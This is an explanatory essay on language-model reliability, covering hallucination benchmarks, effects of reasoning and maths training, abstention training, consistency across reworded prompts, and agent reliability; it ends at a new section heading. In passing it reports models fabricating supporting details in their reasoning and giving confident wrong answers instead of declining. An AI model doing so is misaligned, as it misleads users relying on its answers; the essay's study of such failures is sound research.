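When Fable 5.2 failed to give a fully correct answer, it gave a wrong one between 51% (11.0 ÷ 21.5) and 63% (13.0 ÷ 20.5) of the time. The exact rate is uncertain because the published figures are rounded.

Fable 5.2 was wrong on about 12 questions in 100, compared with about 49 for GPT-5. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because in October 2026 Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy. But that change lowered most models' scores, so it can't explain the improvement. Models also don't seem to have memorised the public questions, since scores on the public and private questions correlated at 0.991 across 86 models and differed by an average of 0.2 points.

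Most of this improvement could come from knowing more. Fable 5.2's hallucination rate of 57% is lower than GPT-5's 81%, but more than double Haiku's 26% a year earlier on the original questions. Other models now decline to answer far more readily. Gemini 4 Carbon, at medium reasoning effort, had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, had a rate of 8%.

A model with a low hallucination rate can rarely mislead anyone and still know too little to help often. For example, a small model that was right on 5% of the questions and had a hallucination rate of 8% would be wrong on 8% of the other 95%, or 7.6% of all the questions.

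Carbon's accuracy must also be well below Fable's. The third-highest net score was 64, and with its 4% hallucination rate, Carbon would have made the top three if its accuracy were much above 65%. A user would therefore get more right answers from Fable but fewer wrong ones from Carbon. If each wrong answer subtracted three points, Fable's score would fall to 79 − 3 × 12 = 43, and Carbon would beat it with any accuracy above about 49%.

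### Claims that need a source

A model can easily decline a short question that has one answer. In a longer answer, it has to determine for each claim whether it has enough information to make it. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 950 opening questions on legal cases, scientific research, medical guidelines and programming. A second model played the user and generated two follow-up questions. The model under test had instructions to cite sources for its factual claims.

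A judging program picked out individual claims, searched for the cited sources and read their full text. It counted a claim as hallucinated if the reference was wrong or the source didn't support the claim. For programming, it judged whole responses and counted a response as hallucinated if it used a package, function or option that didn't exist. The judge agreed with human annotators on 97% of references and 88% of judgments about content, but this check covered only about 120 claims, all on research questions.

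| Hallucination rate | Legal | Research | Medical | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 67.1% | 92.9% | 95.7% | 62.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% | 25.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | 33.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 29.0% |
| GPT-5-nano | 77.3% | 96.9% | 95.3% | 71.0% |
| GPT-5 | 52.8% | 91.1% | 92.8% | 50.3% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 33.5% | 75.3% | 74.0% | 32.2% |
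| GPT-5.2 with reasoning and web search | 35.6% | 52.6% | 48.8% | 15.8% |

Here more able models hallucinated less. Within the Claude and GPT-5 families, the average rate fell at each step from the smallest model to the largest. But the size of the improvement depended on the task type. Opus 4.5 had 59% fewer hallucinated programming responses than Haiku 4.5, but only 10% fewer hallucinated research claims.

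These rates overstate how many claims were false, because a true claim with the wrong source counts as a hallucination. A real reference is also only weak evidence that the source supports the claim. Without web search, 38.6% of Opus 4.5's research claims had a faulty reference, but 83.9% had content the source didn't support. With search, the figures were 7.0% and 29.5% for Opus 4.5, and 6.4% and 51.6% for GPT-5.2.

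HalluHard also reverses the order of Haiku and GPT-5. Haiku had a much lower hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience, but it averaged 79.5% on HalluHard, compared with 71.8% for GPT-5 and 64.8% for GPT-5 with reasoning. This is probably because AA-Omniscience favours a model that declines to answer, while HalluHard requires an essay-like answer and scores the claims in it. A model's caution on short questions may therefore not carry over to long ones.

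In a further experiment, Fan and colleagues asked models 350 short questions about artworks and papers, some real but obscure and others invented. Models tended to decline when the item was invented and to answer wrongly when it was obscure. Fan and colleagues suggest that obscure items appear in the training data just enough for models to attempt an answer. If so, a model trained on a little information about a subject could be less reliable on it than a model trained on none.

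### Safety scores that follow ability

These results show why it matters whether a reliability test measures something other than general ability. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) raised this issue about safety benchmarks in *Safetywashing*. They gave each of 26 chat models a capability score, the first principal component of results on twelve ordinary benchmarks, which accounted for 70.8% of the variance. They calculated the rank correlation between this score and the models' results on each safety benchmark. If the correlation is high, a developer can raise the safety score just by training a larger model. They call it "safetywashing" to present such gains as progress on safety.

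Scores on two tests that developers used to measure alignment with human preferences correlated closely with capability. The correlation was 0.79 for MT-Bench, in which a model grades answers in conversations, and 0.62 for Chatbot Arena, in which users vote. For comparison, the capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 0.68 on average. Ren and colleagues found that many other safety benchmarks also correlated with capability, and that it was hard to predict which ones would. The models they tested, such as Llama 2 and Mixtral, are now old, so the exact correlations may differ for newer models.

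The method helps explain why accuracy and hallucination rates can give different impressions of progress. Accuracy on factual questions tends to rise with capability, but the hallucination rate follows capability less closely, so users need to look at it separately. A low correlation with capability doesn't make a benchmark good, though, as Ren and colleagues point out. A test that scored models at random would also have a low correlation.

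### Training on mathematics

Correlations between models can't show whether improving one ability improves another, since a new model usually differs from the old one in many ways. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested this more directly with models trained on mathematics. Their Transferability Index compares the gain on another group of tests with the gain on maths:

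- gain on a test = (score after − score before) ÷ score before
- Transferability Index = 100 × average gain on the other tests ÷ average gain on the maths tests

An index of 50 means scores on the other tests improved half as much as maths scores, in relative terms, and a negative index means they fell. Huan and colleagues first applied the index to more than 20 existing models that developers had tuned for reasoning. Models trained with reinforcement learning consistently had higher indices than those trained by supervised fine-tuning, many of which had got worse at tests that need little reasoning.

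They then trained one base model, Qwen3-14B, on the same maths problems in different ways. In reinforcement learning, the model earned a reward when its final answer was correct. In supervised fine-tuning, it learned from correct solutions by a larger model, which either reasoned at length or answered with its reasoning mode off. The gains below are calculated from their published scores.

| | Reinforcement learning | Fine-tuning on long reasoning | Fine-tuning on direct solutions |
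|---|---|---|---|
| Average gain on maths | 176% | 157% | 18% |
| Average gain on tests needing little reasoning | 52% | −65% | −45% |
| Index for those tests | 29 | −41 | −250 |
| Index for other reasoning tests | 80 | 69 | 742 |

A weakness of the index is that dividing by a small gain produces extreme figures, such as the 742 in the last column. Fine-tuning on direct solutions caused a smaller loss than fine-tuning on long reasoning (45% against 65%), but its index looks six times worse because it hardly improved maths.

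The index also gives great weight to tests on which the base model did badly. Most of the reinforcement learning model's gain on tests that need little reasoning came from CoQA, a conversational question-answering test, where the score rose from 10.0 to 28.2. Without CoQA, the index would be about 5 instead of 29. So the evidence that reinforcement learning did little harm to other abilities is stronger than the evidence that it improved them.

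One reason may be that reinforcement learning changed the model less. Huan and colleagues asked for a resignation email and counted the tokens (words or parts of words) in each reply that training had made more or less likely relative to the alternatives. There were 14 in the reinforcement learning model's reply and 158 in a fine-tuned model's. The fine-tuned model's email included patterns from long maths solutions, such as repeated uses of "Wait".

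None of these tests measures how well a model recalls facts. The closest is HaluEval, which tests whether a model can recognise a hallucinated answer. The base model scored 35.7%, the reinforcement learning model 40.7% and the two fine-tuned models 2.3% and 3.3%. Since guessing between two options would give about 50%, scores near zero probably mean the fine-tuned models didn't answer in the required form. The results therefore don't show how training on maths affects factual reliability.

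Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Does Learning Mathematical Problem-Solving Generalize to Broader Reasoning?*, also found that the form of maths training affects whether it improves other reasoning. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B on short maths solutions mixed with general conversation. Compared with training on conversation alone, this raised the model's score on GSM8K, a test of school arithmetic, from 40.7% to 72.4%, but lowered its score on six of eight general reasoning tests. By contrast, LIMO, a model fine-tuned on just 817 maths examples with long solutions, improved by about a tenth on both graduate-level science questions and a logic test. Supervised fine-tuning on maths can therefore improve other reasoning if the solutions show extended reasoning.

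### Does reasoning training cause hallucination?

Developers use similar methods to produce reasoning models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Studies have reached different conclusions about how this affects factual accuracy. Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, compared six reasoning models with ordinary counterparts on three tests of hallucination, and found that the reasoning models hallucinated much more often. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, measured accuracy on SimpleQA and on TriviaQA, an easier set of factual questions, and found that the effect depended on which stages of training a model had gone through.

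| Training | Reasoning model | SimpleQA, before and after | TriviaQA, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | DeepSeek-R1 | 23.8% → 28.5% | 76.8% → 79.0% |
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | GLM-4-Z1-32B | 8.4% → 9.0% | 68.1% → 70.8% |
| Reinforcement learning only | DAPO-Qwen-32B | 9.7% → 5.9% | 64.1% → 58.5% |
| Reinforcement learning only | MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | 4.9% → 1.8% | 45.4% → 15.5% |
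| Fine-tuning only | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 7.2% → 3.9% | 63.2% → 47.2% |
| Fine-tuning only | R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 21.9% → 16.9% | 74.1% → 75.2% |

All four models that went through the full training sequence became more accurate on both tests. The three with reinforcement learning alone became less accurate on TriviaQA, and two of them also became less accurate on SimpleQA. All five with fine-tuning alone had lower accuracy when averaged across the two tests.

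The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Four of Li and Ng's six reasoning models were fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's solutions, a method that Yao and colleagues also found harmful. The studies conflict most clearly over DeepSeek-R1 itself. Li and Ng found that it hallucinated more than DeepSeek-V3, while Yao and colleagues found it more accurate.

Both findings can be true. One of Li and Ng's tests had models choose between two candidate answers, and another, TruthfulQA, covers popular misconceptions. Yao and colleagues tested recall and counted only right answers, so their scores don't separate wrong answers from abstentions. If V3 had declined 20 of every 100 SimpleQA questions and R1 only 10, V3 would have given 56.2 wrong answers and R1 61.5. The more accurate model would then have hallucinated more.

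The finding about the full sequence of training is also less certain than the table suggests. The gains on SimpleQA were small, from 0.6 to 4.7 points. One of the four comparisons was between Qwen3-32B with reasoning switched on and off, so it shows the effect of reasoning before answering rather than training. The models given the full sequence of training were also their companies' main products, so the companies may have trained them better in other ways.

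Some of the lost accuracy may come from failures in reasoning or answering rather than lost knowledge. Yao and colleagues found that models trained with only one of the two training methods often got stuck repeating the same flawed line of thought. Those trained with reinforcement learning alone also sometimes gave a final answer that didn't match their reasoning. Such failures could partly explain MiMo's fall from 45.4% to 15.5% on TriviaQA.

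Li and Ng offer a mathematical explanation for why reinforcement learning might encourage hallucination. Suppose that a model earns 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, and that an attempt is correct with probability p. Only successful attempts change the model. Relative to the square of the average change, the variance is:

(1 − p) ÷ p

This is 1 when p is 0.5 but 99 when p is 0.01, so on hard questions the model gets a rare, large update and otherwise learns nothing. To find correct answers, it has to keep trying varied ones, which Li and Ng argue increases the risk of false statements. If it becomes certain of a wrong answer, it never earns a reward and so gets no signal to change. The argument explains well why this training might fail to remove errors, but it explains less well why a model would make more of them after training.

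### Longer reasoning changes how often a model answers

A user can also make a finished model reason for longer. In Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, 14 models answered factual questions from memory at several levels of effort. Most didn't become consistently more accurate. Their "hallucination ratio" is the number of wrong answers divided by all questions, which differs from Artificial Analysis' rate, and it can be split in two:

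wrong answers ÷ all questions = share of questions answered × share of those answers that are wrong

Longer reasoning mostly changed whether the models answered or declined, and it gave neither model many new correct answers. On SimpleQA, the hallucination ratio rose by 25 points for gpt-oss-20b, and 95.0% of its new hallucinations were on questions that it had declined at low effort. Grok-3 mini's ratio fell by 4.4 points. Of the questions on which it hallucinated only at low effort, it declined 93.1% at high effort and answered 6.9% correctly.

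Zhao and colleagues saw how this happened in gpt-oss-20b's written reasoning. On a question about when a researcher had received an honour, the reasoning raised 2005 as a possibility, added made-up supporting details, and then treated the date as fairly certain. The model gave 2005 as its answer, which was wrong. At high effort, the wrong answer first appeared 17% of the way through the reasoning on average, compared with 46% at low effort, so more of the reasoning went into supporting an early guess.

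There is also a mathematical limit. If a model has no information about a fact, thinking can't create any. Let m be the number of equally likely answers and I the information that the model has about the right one, measured in bits, where each bit halves the possibilities. A result from information theory called Fano's inequality then gives:

chance of failing to give the right answer ≥ 1 − (I + 1) ÷ log₂ m

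For a birthday, m is 365 and log₂ m is about 8.5. With no information about the date, the model must fail at least 88% of the time, however long it reasons. This bound is loose, since a random guess would fail 99.7% of the time. With two bits of information, the bound falls to about 65%.

The limit doesn't apply where the model has the information but hasn't used it. This fits the scientist-matching test by Hu and colleagues, in which Claude often had both relevant facts and made far fewer errors when it reasoned more. The same point explains why reasoning helps more when a model can search. On BrowseComp-Plus, a set of questions about hard-to-find information, more reasoning with a search tool raised GPT-5 mini's accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% and cut wrong answers from 16.6% to 8.0%. Without search, almost 20 times as much reasoning left its accuracy unchanged and raised the share of wrong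 answers by more than 10 points.

HalluHard found that reasoning had mixed effects on hallucination in longer answers. On legal questions, GPT-5.2 hallucinated in 46.4% of claims without reasoning, 28.8% at low reasoning effort, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high. Opus 4.5's rate stayed between 44.7% and 46.2% at every level. Both models cited more sources as effort increased, which gave them more opportunities for error.

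### Rewarding a model for declining

If a model's willingness to answer can change while its knowledge stays the same, developers can also train that willingness directly. During training, Li and Ng check each sentence of the model's reasoning against reference material, rewarding supported sentences and penalising contradicted ones. They report fewer hallucinations and better maths results with this method.

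*REIN* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) instead rewards abstention where the model seems unable to answer. During training, the model attempts each question 16 times. If at least one attempt is correct, the training rewards right answers and penalizes declining to answer. If none is correct, it rewards saying "I don't know". The model also learns to judge its own reasoning before it gives a final answer.

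The results for Qwen2.5-7B on MATH, a set of competition problems, show how this differs from just telling a model that it may decline:

| Version of the model | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard chat version | 49.8% | 50.2% | 0% |
| Prompted to say "I don't know" when unsure | 38.7% | 32.8% | 28.5% |
| Trained with REIN | 50.9% | 32.6% | 16.5% |

The prompt and the training cut wrong answers by about the same amount, but the prompt also lowered accuracy by 11 points. With the prompt, the model declined many questions it could have answered. REIN avoided this loss, possibly in part because it also rewarded correct answers and so gave the model more practice. Huang and colleagues tested the method only on maths and common-sense questions, where a model can often work out the answer, so it is uncertain how well the method would reduce guessing about obscure facts.

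## Whether success on hard tasks means success on easy, repeated or reworded ones

A person who can solve differential equations can almost always add up a restaurant bill. People usually learn easy material before hard material, keep a skill from one day to the next, and answer a question the same way when it is reworded. A user who expects the same of a language model will take one impressive answer as evidence that the model will also answer easier, repeated and reworded questions correctly. This assumes less than inferring factual accuracy from good essays, since the task type may not change. It still assumes that competence brings reliability, because reliability includes consistency.

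### What people expect after seeing one answer

Keyon Vafa, Ashesh Rambachan and Sendhil Mullainathan measured such expectations in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*. Each participant estimated the chance that an unnamed model would answer a question correctly, then saw how the model had answered a different question and could revise the estimate. The questions came from MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard, a set of tasks meant to be difficult for models.

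Most pairs of questions didn't change anyone's expectations, so after each stage of the survey the researchers trained BERT, a small language model, to pick pairs more likely to do so. On 492 test pairs, BERT separated those that changed people's expectations from those that didn't with an AUROC of 0.81. A method that used only whether the first answer was right scored 0.60. People's generalisations therefore follow a pattern that depends on what the two questions are about.

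Wrong answers had more influence on people's expectations than right ones. For random pairs of questions, BERT predicted an average 46% chance that a wrong answer to one would change someone's expectation about the other, compared with 32% for a right answer. In one example, a right answer to a basic question about colour did little to change what people expected on a complex chemistry question, but a wrong answer was more likely to change it. This fits the belief that anyone who can solve hard problems can solve easy ones, which implies that someone who fails an easy question will fail hard ones too.

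Language models can succeed on a hard task and then fail an easier or very similar one. Llama-2 70B correctly answered an economics question about income and saving, which made people more confident that it could do a sum with single-digit numbers, but it got the sum wrong. It also worked out which position a footballer was playing after a series of swaps, then failed on a nearly identical puzzle.

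Such gaps can make a more capable model less reliable in use. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, while another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which is simpler. A user tries both and gives the first model ten arithmetic problems, all of which it solves. After seeing the second model handle multivariable calculus, the user gives it ten problems of each of the three kinds, and it gets a third of them wrong because it fails all the single-variable ones.

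To compare real models, the researchers scored how well people's expectations matched the results. Let b be the person's belief that the model will answer a question correctly, and let y be 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't:

score = y × b + α × (1 − y) × (1 − b)

They averaged this over pairs of questions and divided the average by the highest possible value. The weight α sets how much it matters to doubt the model on questions it will get wrong. α is 1 for a user who relies on the model whenever its chance of being right is above 50%, and 99 for a user who requires 99%.

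| Model | 50% required | 90% required | 99% required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 7B | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.381 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.382 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 ranked first of eight models at the 50% threshold and last at the 99% threshold. The researchers conclude that larger models can create false confidence, plausibly because people see more right answers from a better model and so expect more of it, even on questions it will get wrong.

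The effect is smaller than the change in rank suggests. At the 99% threshold, the score is close to people's average doubt that the model will correctly answer the questions it gets wrong. A score of 0.379 means that people gave the model roughly a 62% chance of answering those questions correctly, compared with 61% for Alpaca. That difference is based on 500 sampled pairs and on beliefs predicted by BERT, so it could easily be chance. The results are better evidence that people trust all eight models too much on questions the models get wrong than that people trust the larger models more.

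### Errors on easy questions

*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) compared several families of models on questions that people had rated for difficulty. The models did better on questions that people found easier, but even the larger and more heavily post-trained models had no range of easy questions that users could trust them to answer without error. Those models also avoided fewer questions than earlier ones, and often gave a plausible wrong answer instead.

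All those models are now old, and errors on easy benchmarks could also come from wrong answer keys. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, checked this for fifteen older benchmarks on which models already did well. They gave the questions to several leading models, inspected every question that at least one model got wrong, and corrected or removed the faulty ones. They removed 26 of the 300 questions they sampled from GSM8K, the test of school arithmetic. On most of the benchmarks, faulty questions accounted for more than half of the models' apparent failures.

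On most of the cleaned benchmarks, every model still made at least one real error. One question described someone who stirred coffee with a pen, which was a bad idea because "it got full of ink". Most models, including o3-mini and DeepSeek-V3, failed to identify "it" as the coffee. On some questions that asked which of two events came second, several models named the first event more than 85% of the time. A score of 95% on an easy benchmark can therefore hide both bad questions and a consistent weakness in the model.

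### Four versions of the same easy question

Newer models do much better than older ones on easy tasks but still don't solve them every time. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), most of them at Google DeepMind, tested 18 models on 544 elementary prompts. The title plays on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of very hard expert questions. One prompt shows coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front aren't steaming. Others ask the model to reorder a list, follow a formatting rule or track an object through a series of moves. About 58% of the prompts include an image.

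The prompts form 136 families, each with an original, called the seed, and three variants that rename things, reorder clauses or change details of the picture. The correct answer may change, but the skill and the difficulty are meant to stay the same. Each model attempted every prompt six times without tools.

The main measure, family pass^4, extends pass^k from one prompt to four. If a model gets prompt j right in c_j of its six attempts, then:

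family pass^4 = product over the four prompts of C(c_j, 4) ÷ C(6, 4)

This is the chance that 16 attempts are all correct when four are drawn at random from the six at each prompt. The exam score is the average over the 136 families.

The measure is strict. A prompt contributes a factor of 1 if the model solves it in all six attempts, 0.33 (5 ÷ 15) if it solves it in five, 0.07 (1 ÷ 15) if in four, and 0 if in three or fewer. A model that gets 23 of the 24 attempts in a family right therefore scores 0.33.

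The five best models got 96% to 98% of single attempts right, but their average family pass^4 was 85.8%. Small differences in accuracy on single attempts became large differences on families. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single attempts and 29.4 points behind on families, although 4.4 of those points came from refusals, which count as failures.

Requiring a model to succeed 16 times inevitably lowers its score, so the table compares the measured score with two estimates of what independent errors would produce. The third column is single-attempt accuracy raised to the sixteenth power, which assumes that all 16 attempts are independent. The fourth is the average chance of succeeding on all four attempts at one prompt, raised to the fourth power. This allows errors to cluster on a prompt but assumes that the four prompts in a family are independent.

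| Model | One attempt | All 16, if attempts were independent | All 16, if prompts were independent | All 16, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 70% | 90% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 49% | 77% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 34% | 70% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 23% | 59% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 0.2% | 8% | 18.6% |

Every model did far better than it would have if its errors fell at random. A model tends to get a prompt right every time or wrong repeatedly, so its errors affect fewer families than the same number of scattered errors would. The measured scores are much closer to the fourth column, which means that failing one prompt is a weak predictor of failing the others in its family. Among the twelve best models, in 61% to 85% of the families with any failure, the model failed only one prompt and solved the other three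 in all six attempts.

Because of this clustering, repeating a prompt is a poor way for a user to check an answer. A model that has misread a prompt will often misread it again, so two matching answers may be the same mistake. Rewording the prompt is a better check, since the model will usually get the new version right. The weakest model in the table, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, scored more than twice what independent prompts would give. Its errors also cluster by family, as one would expect of a model that lacks some of the skills altogether.

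Asking another company's model is a limited safeguard, because different models often fail on the same prompt. In 83 of the 122 families that at least two models failed, a single prompt accounted for at least half of the failed attempts. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. Models failed 78 of 108 attempts at that variant, compared with 11 failed attempts across the other three variants combined.

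Kelly and colleagues conclude that leading models rarely fail for lack of ability, because the top models succeed in at least one of the 16 attempts in nearly every family. But that is a very lenient test, since one success on any of the four prompts is enough. GPT-6.2 Astra's results on single prompts suggest a different conclusion, because nearly all its failures were on prompts that it got wrong every time. Its chance of at least one success in four attempts at a prompt was 97.9%, and its chance of four successes was 97.5%. Weaker models were more erratic. For GPT-6 Luna, the figures were 85.4% and 60.9%.

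### How easy and how typical the exam is

The most important objection is that the researchers chose prompts that had already made models fail. A seed qualified only if at least one of five models had failed it at least once in four attempts, and each variant had to cause a failure in a panel of seven. The exam therefore can't show how often a model fails on ordinary easy requests, and its error rates are probably much higher than a user would see. Kelly and colleagues acknowledge this but point out that 16 of the 18 models came out after they had finished collecting prompts, so they did not select prompts for those models' own failures. But new models may share weaknesses with earlier ones from the same companies.

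The selection may also make failures more concentrated on individual prompts than they are in everyday use. Every variant had to cause a failure of its own, which favours prompts that each contain a particular trap, such as two overlapping keys that look like one.

Four people tried each seed without a calculator or other aids, and the researchers kept only seeds that at least three of them solved. People answered the final seeds correctly 90.8% of the time, which is below the best models' single-attempt accuracy on the whole exam. Nobody measured how often one person would solve all four versions four times each. The exam shows that models sometimes fail tasks that most people can do, but not that models are less consistent than people.

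It does show clearly that different things are hard for models and for people. People were least accurate at logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. Counting objects and reading text in pictures were among the models' worst categories but among the easiest for people. Across 19 categories, the rank correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues found nearly the reverse in 2024, though their questions were text only and had not been selected to trip up models. A person's sense of what is easy can thus be a poor guide to what a model can be trusted to do, especially when an image is involved.

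About 73% of the wrong answers came from visual errors, such as miscounting or misjudging a direction. The nine best models scored 83% to 97% on families of text prompts and 64% to 89% on families with images. Another 8% of wrong answers resemble the errors that McCoy and colleagues traced to text prediction, in which a model gives a likely answer instead of the correct one. For example, a model would give the textbook solution to a famous riddle when the prompt had changed the riddle's key condition.

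More reasoning fixed many of the text errors but few of the visual ones. When Gemini 4 Carbon went from low to high effort, its family pass^4 rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on maths and symbol tasks, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision. Some models gained almost nothing overall. Gemini 4 Neon, for example, scored 86.8% at low effort and 85.8% at its highest.

### Agents that succeed only some of the time

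Many users now give models longer jobs as agents, such as searching the web, editing files or changing a booking. A single mistake can spoil the whole job, and the agent may take different steps each time. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University tested how reliably 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 do such work.

The researchers used the 165 tasks in the validation set of GAIA, a test of general assistants, which require browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. They also used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, the customer service test, because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24. Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers also gave it five paraphrases of each instruction, made its tools fail 20% of the time, and changed details such as the names of data fields or the format of dates.

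From these runs they calculated twelve metrics in four groups:

| Group | What the metrics measure |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, use the same kinds of action, follow the same order and cost about the same |
| Robustness | How much accuracy survives faulty tools, changed data formats and paraphrased instructions |
| Predictability | How well the agent's stated confidence matches its results, in three ways |
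| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how much harm that could do |

The overall reliability score averages the first three groups. Rabanser and colleagues left safety out because an average could hide rare but disastrous failures.

Outcome consistency is the metric that comes closest to measuring whether an agent that did a job once will do it again. Each task contributes (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. A task that always succeeds or always fails contributes 1, one with four successes in five runs contributes 0.36, and one with three contributes 0.04. Scores were modest for all 15 models, and the newest weren't reliably better on both benchmarks. Results varied between runs even though the researchers turned off random sampling wherever the model allowed it. Differences in how busy servers process the same calculation can be enough to change what an agent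 does.

Overall reliability rose only slightly over the two years, while accuracy rose steadily. This is partly because an agent can become less consistent as it becomes more accurate. Suppose an old agent solves four of ten tasks in every run and never solves the other six. A new agent still solves the four every time, and solves each of the other six in three runs out of five.

| Invented agent | Accuracy | Outcome consistency |
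|---|---|---|
| Old | 4 ÷ 10 = 40% | (10 × 1) ÷ 10 = 1.00 |
| New | (4 + 6 × 0.6) ÷ 10 = 76% | (4 × 1 + 6 × 0.04) ÷ 10 = 0.42 |

The new agent is at least as good at every task, but it is much less consistent because it sometimes solves six of the tasks that the old agent never solved. Its consistency will rise only when it starts to solve them nearly every time. A user who needs the work done would still choose the new agent, unless unpredictable failures are much more harmful than predictable ones.

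Other parts of the score had little room to rise because most models already handled faulty tools and changed data formats well. Rabanser and colleagues also suggest that developers may have trained for calibration and safety, which improved noticeably, but not for consistency. A more capable model can also do a task in more ways, so its behavior can vary more. The gains also depended on the type of task. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench, where the agent chooses from a fixed set of actions, but barely on GAIA, where it has to deal with the whole web.

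Reliability needs to be measured separately from accuracy because two agents with the same accuracy can be very different to work with. If an agent always fails the same tenth of its tasks, a company can send those tasks to a person, but if it fails a different tenth each day, someone has to check everything. One objection is that a good enough model will be reliable anyway. Rabanser and colleagues accept that an agent with 100% accuracy is also perfectly consistent, but current agents are well short of that.

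The study covers only two benchmarks, with one agent setup on each, but the same agent's scores varied a great deal between them. The project's website, Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Key Findings*, warns that an agent that is reliable on open-ended reasoning may struggle with structured customer service, and vice versa. Reliability therefore needs measuring for each task type, as accuracy does.

### Whether larger models are more reliable

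The title of the 2024 *Nature* paper suggested that larger models were becoming less reliable. Later results vary with what researchers measure. On *Humanity's First Exam*, a company's larger models generally had higher family scores than its smaller ones, with exceptions such as Gemini 4 Neon, which beat the larger Gemini 4 Carbon by about five points. In the Princeton study, larger models were generally better calibrated and more robust, but smaller ones were often at least as consistent.

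Larger models may also do better at the start of an answer but then deteriorate faster. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) compared models with a stronger one at each point in a response. As models grew, the gap in knowledge at the start shrank by up to 7 times, but the decline over the course of the response grew by up to 39 times. One fabrication tended to lead to another. The models whose sizes the paper gives have between 1.7 and 14 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, so the pattern may not hold for leading models. If it does, a correct answer to a short question would be weak evidence that the end of a long answer is correct.

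### Reworded instructions

In ordinary use, people seldom repeat a request word for word. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, tested what happens when they change it a little. They started with IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with requirements that a program can check, such as writing at least 400 words. They then had a language model write nine close relatives of each prompt, of three kinds:

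- three rephrasings, which ask for the same thing in other words
- three with an extra, compatible requirement, such as a blank line between paragraphs
- three with a changed requirement or setting, such as "around 450 words" instead of "at least 400"

A second model checked the new prompts for mistakes. The researchers' measure, reliable@10, is the share of the 541 cases in which a model meets the requirements of the original prompt and all nine variants. For variants with extra requirements, they checked only the original requirements, so a model couldn't lose points by ignoring the additions.

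| Model | Original alone | Original and 3 rephrasings | Original and 3 with an extra requirement | Original and 3 with a change | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.9% | 90.4% | 86.5% | 88.7% | 78.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 92.1% | 88.9% | 80.0% | 80.6% | 71.0% |
| GPT-3.5 (November 2023 version) | 61.6% | 48.4% | 41.0% | 37.8% | 27.9% |

GPT-5 was the most reliable of the 46 models, but it still failed at least one version in more than a fifth of the cases. Pure rephrasing reduced reliability the least. Most of the drop came from prompts that asked for something slightly different, so the results reflect small changes to the task as much as changes in wording. In a pilot test, for example, Qwen3-8B met the length limit for some prompts when it was "at most 600" words but missed it when the limit was 610.

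GPT-5's fall from 95.9% to 78.4% isn't surprising because, as with repeated attempts, it had to pass ten versions of each request instead of one. If it had a 95.9% chance on each version and its errors were independent, it would pass all ten in about 66% of cases. Its actual score is higher, so its errors must be concentrated in certain requests that it fails in several versions. The researchers also ran each prompt only once. Some models' results vary between runs of the same prompt, so the rewording may not explain the whole fall.

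The models' ranking changed less than their scores, but still noticeably. Gemma 3 27B was 17th of the 26 open models on the original prompts and 7th on all ten versions. A user choosing by the standard score would have ranked it below several less dependable models. Newer and larger models generally did better on both measures.

IFEval checks form and not content, so a response can pass with wrong facts. The study is therefore limited evidence about knowledge tasks. The failures it measures are unusually easy to fix, because a program can count words and a user can generate several responses and keep one that passes. No comparable program can check which of three dates is correct. With three tries at each prompt, the small Qwen3-4B overtook Llama 3.3 70B, the best of the open models with a single try. Dong and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on other families of related prompts, and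 its score on all ten versions rose steadily. Training it on general instructions lowered the score slightly.

An agent's sensitivity to wording depends on the task. In the Princeton study, most leading models lost little accuracy on τ-bench when the researchers paraphrased the customer's request, but several lost much more on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that τ-bench's limited set of actions restricts how much a misunderstanding can compound. On GAIA, a slightly different reading can lead to a different web search, and every later step then builds on the wrong results. Paraphrasing also hurt performance more than broken tools did, though most engineers would expect the opposite.

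## Whether a model can tell which task types it will fail

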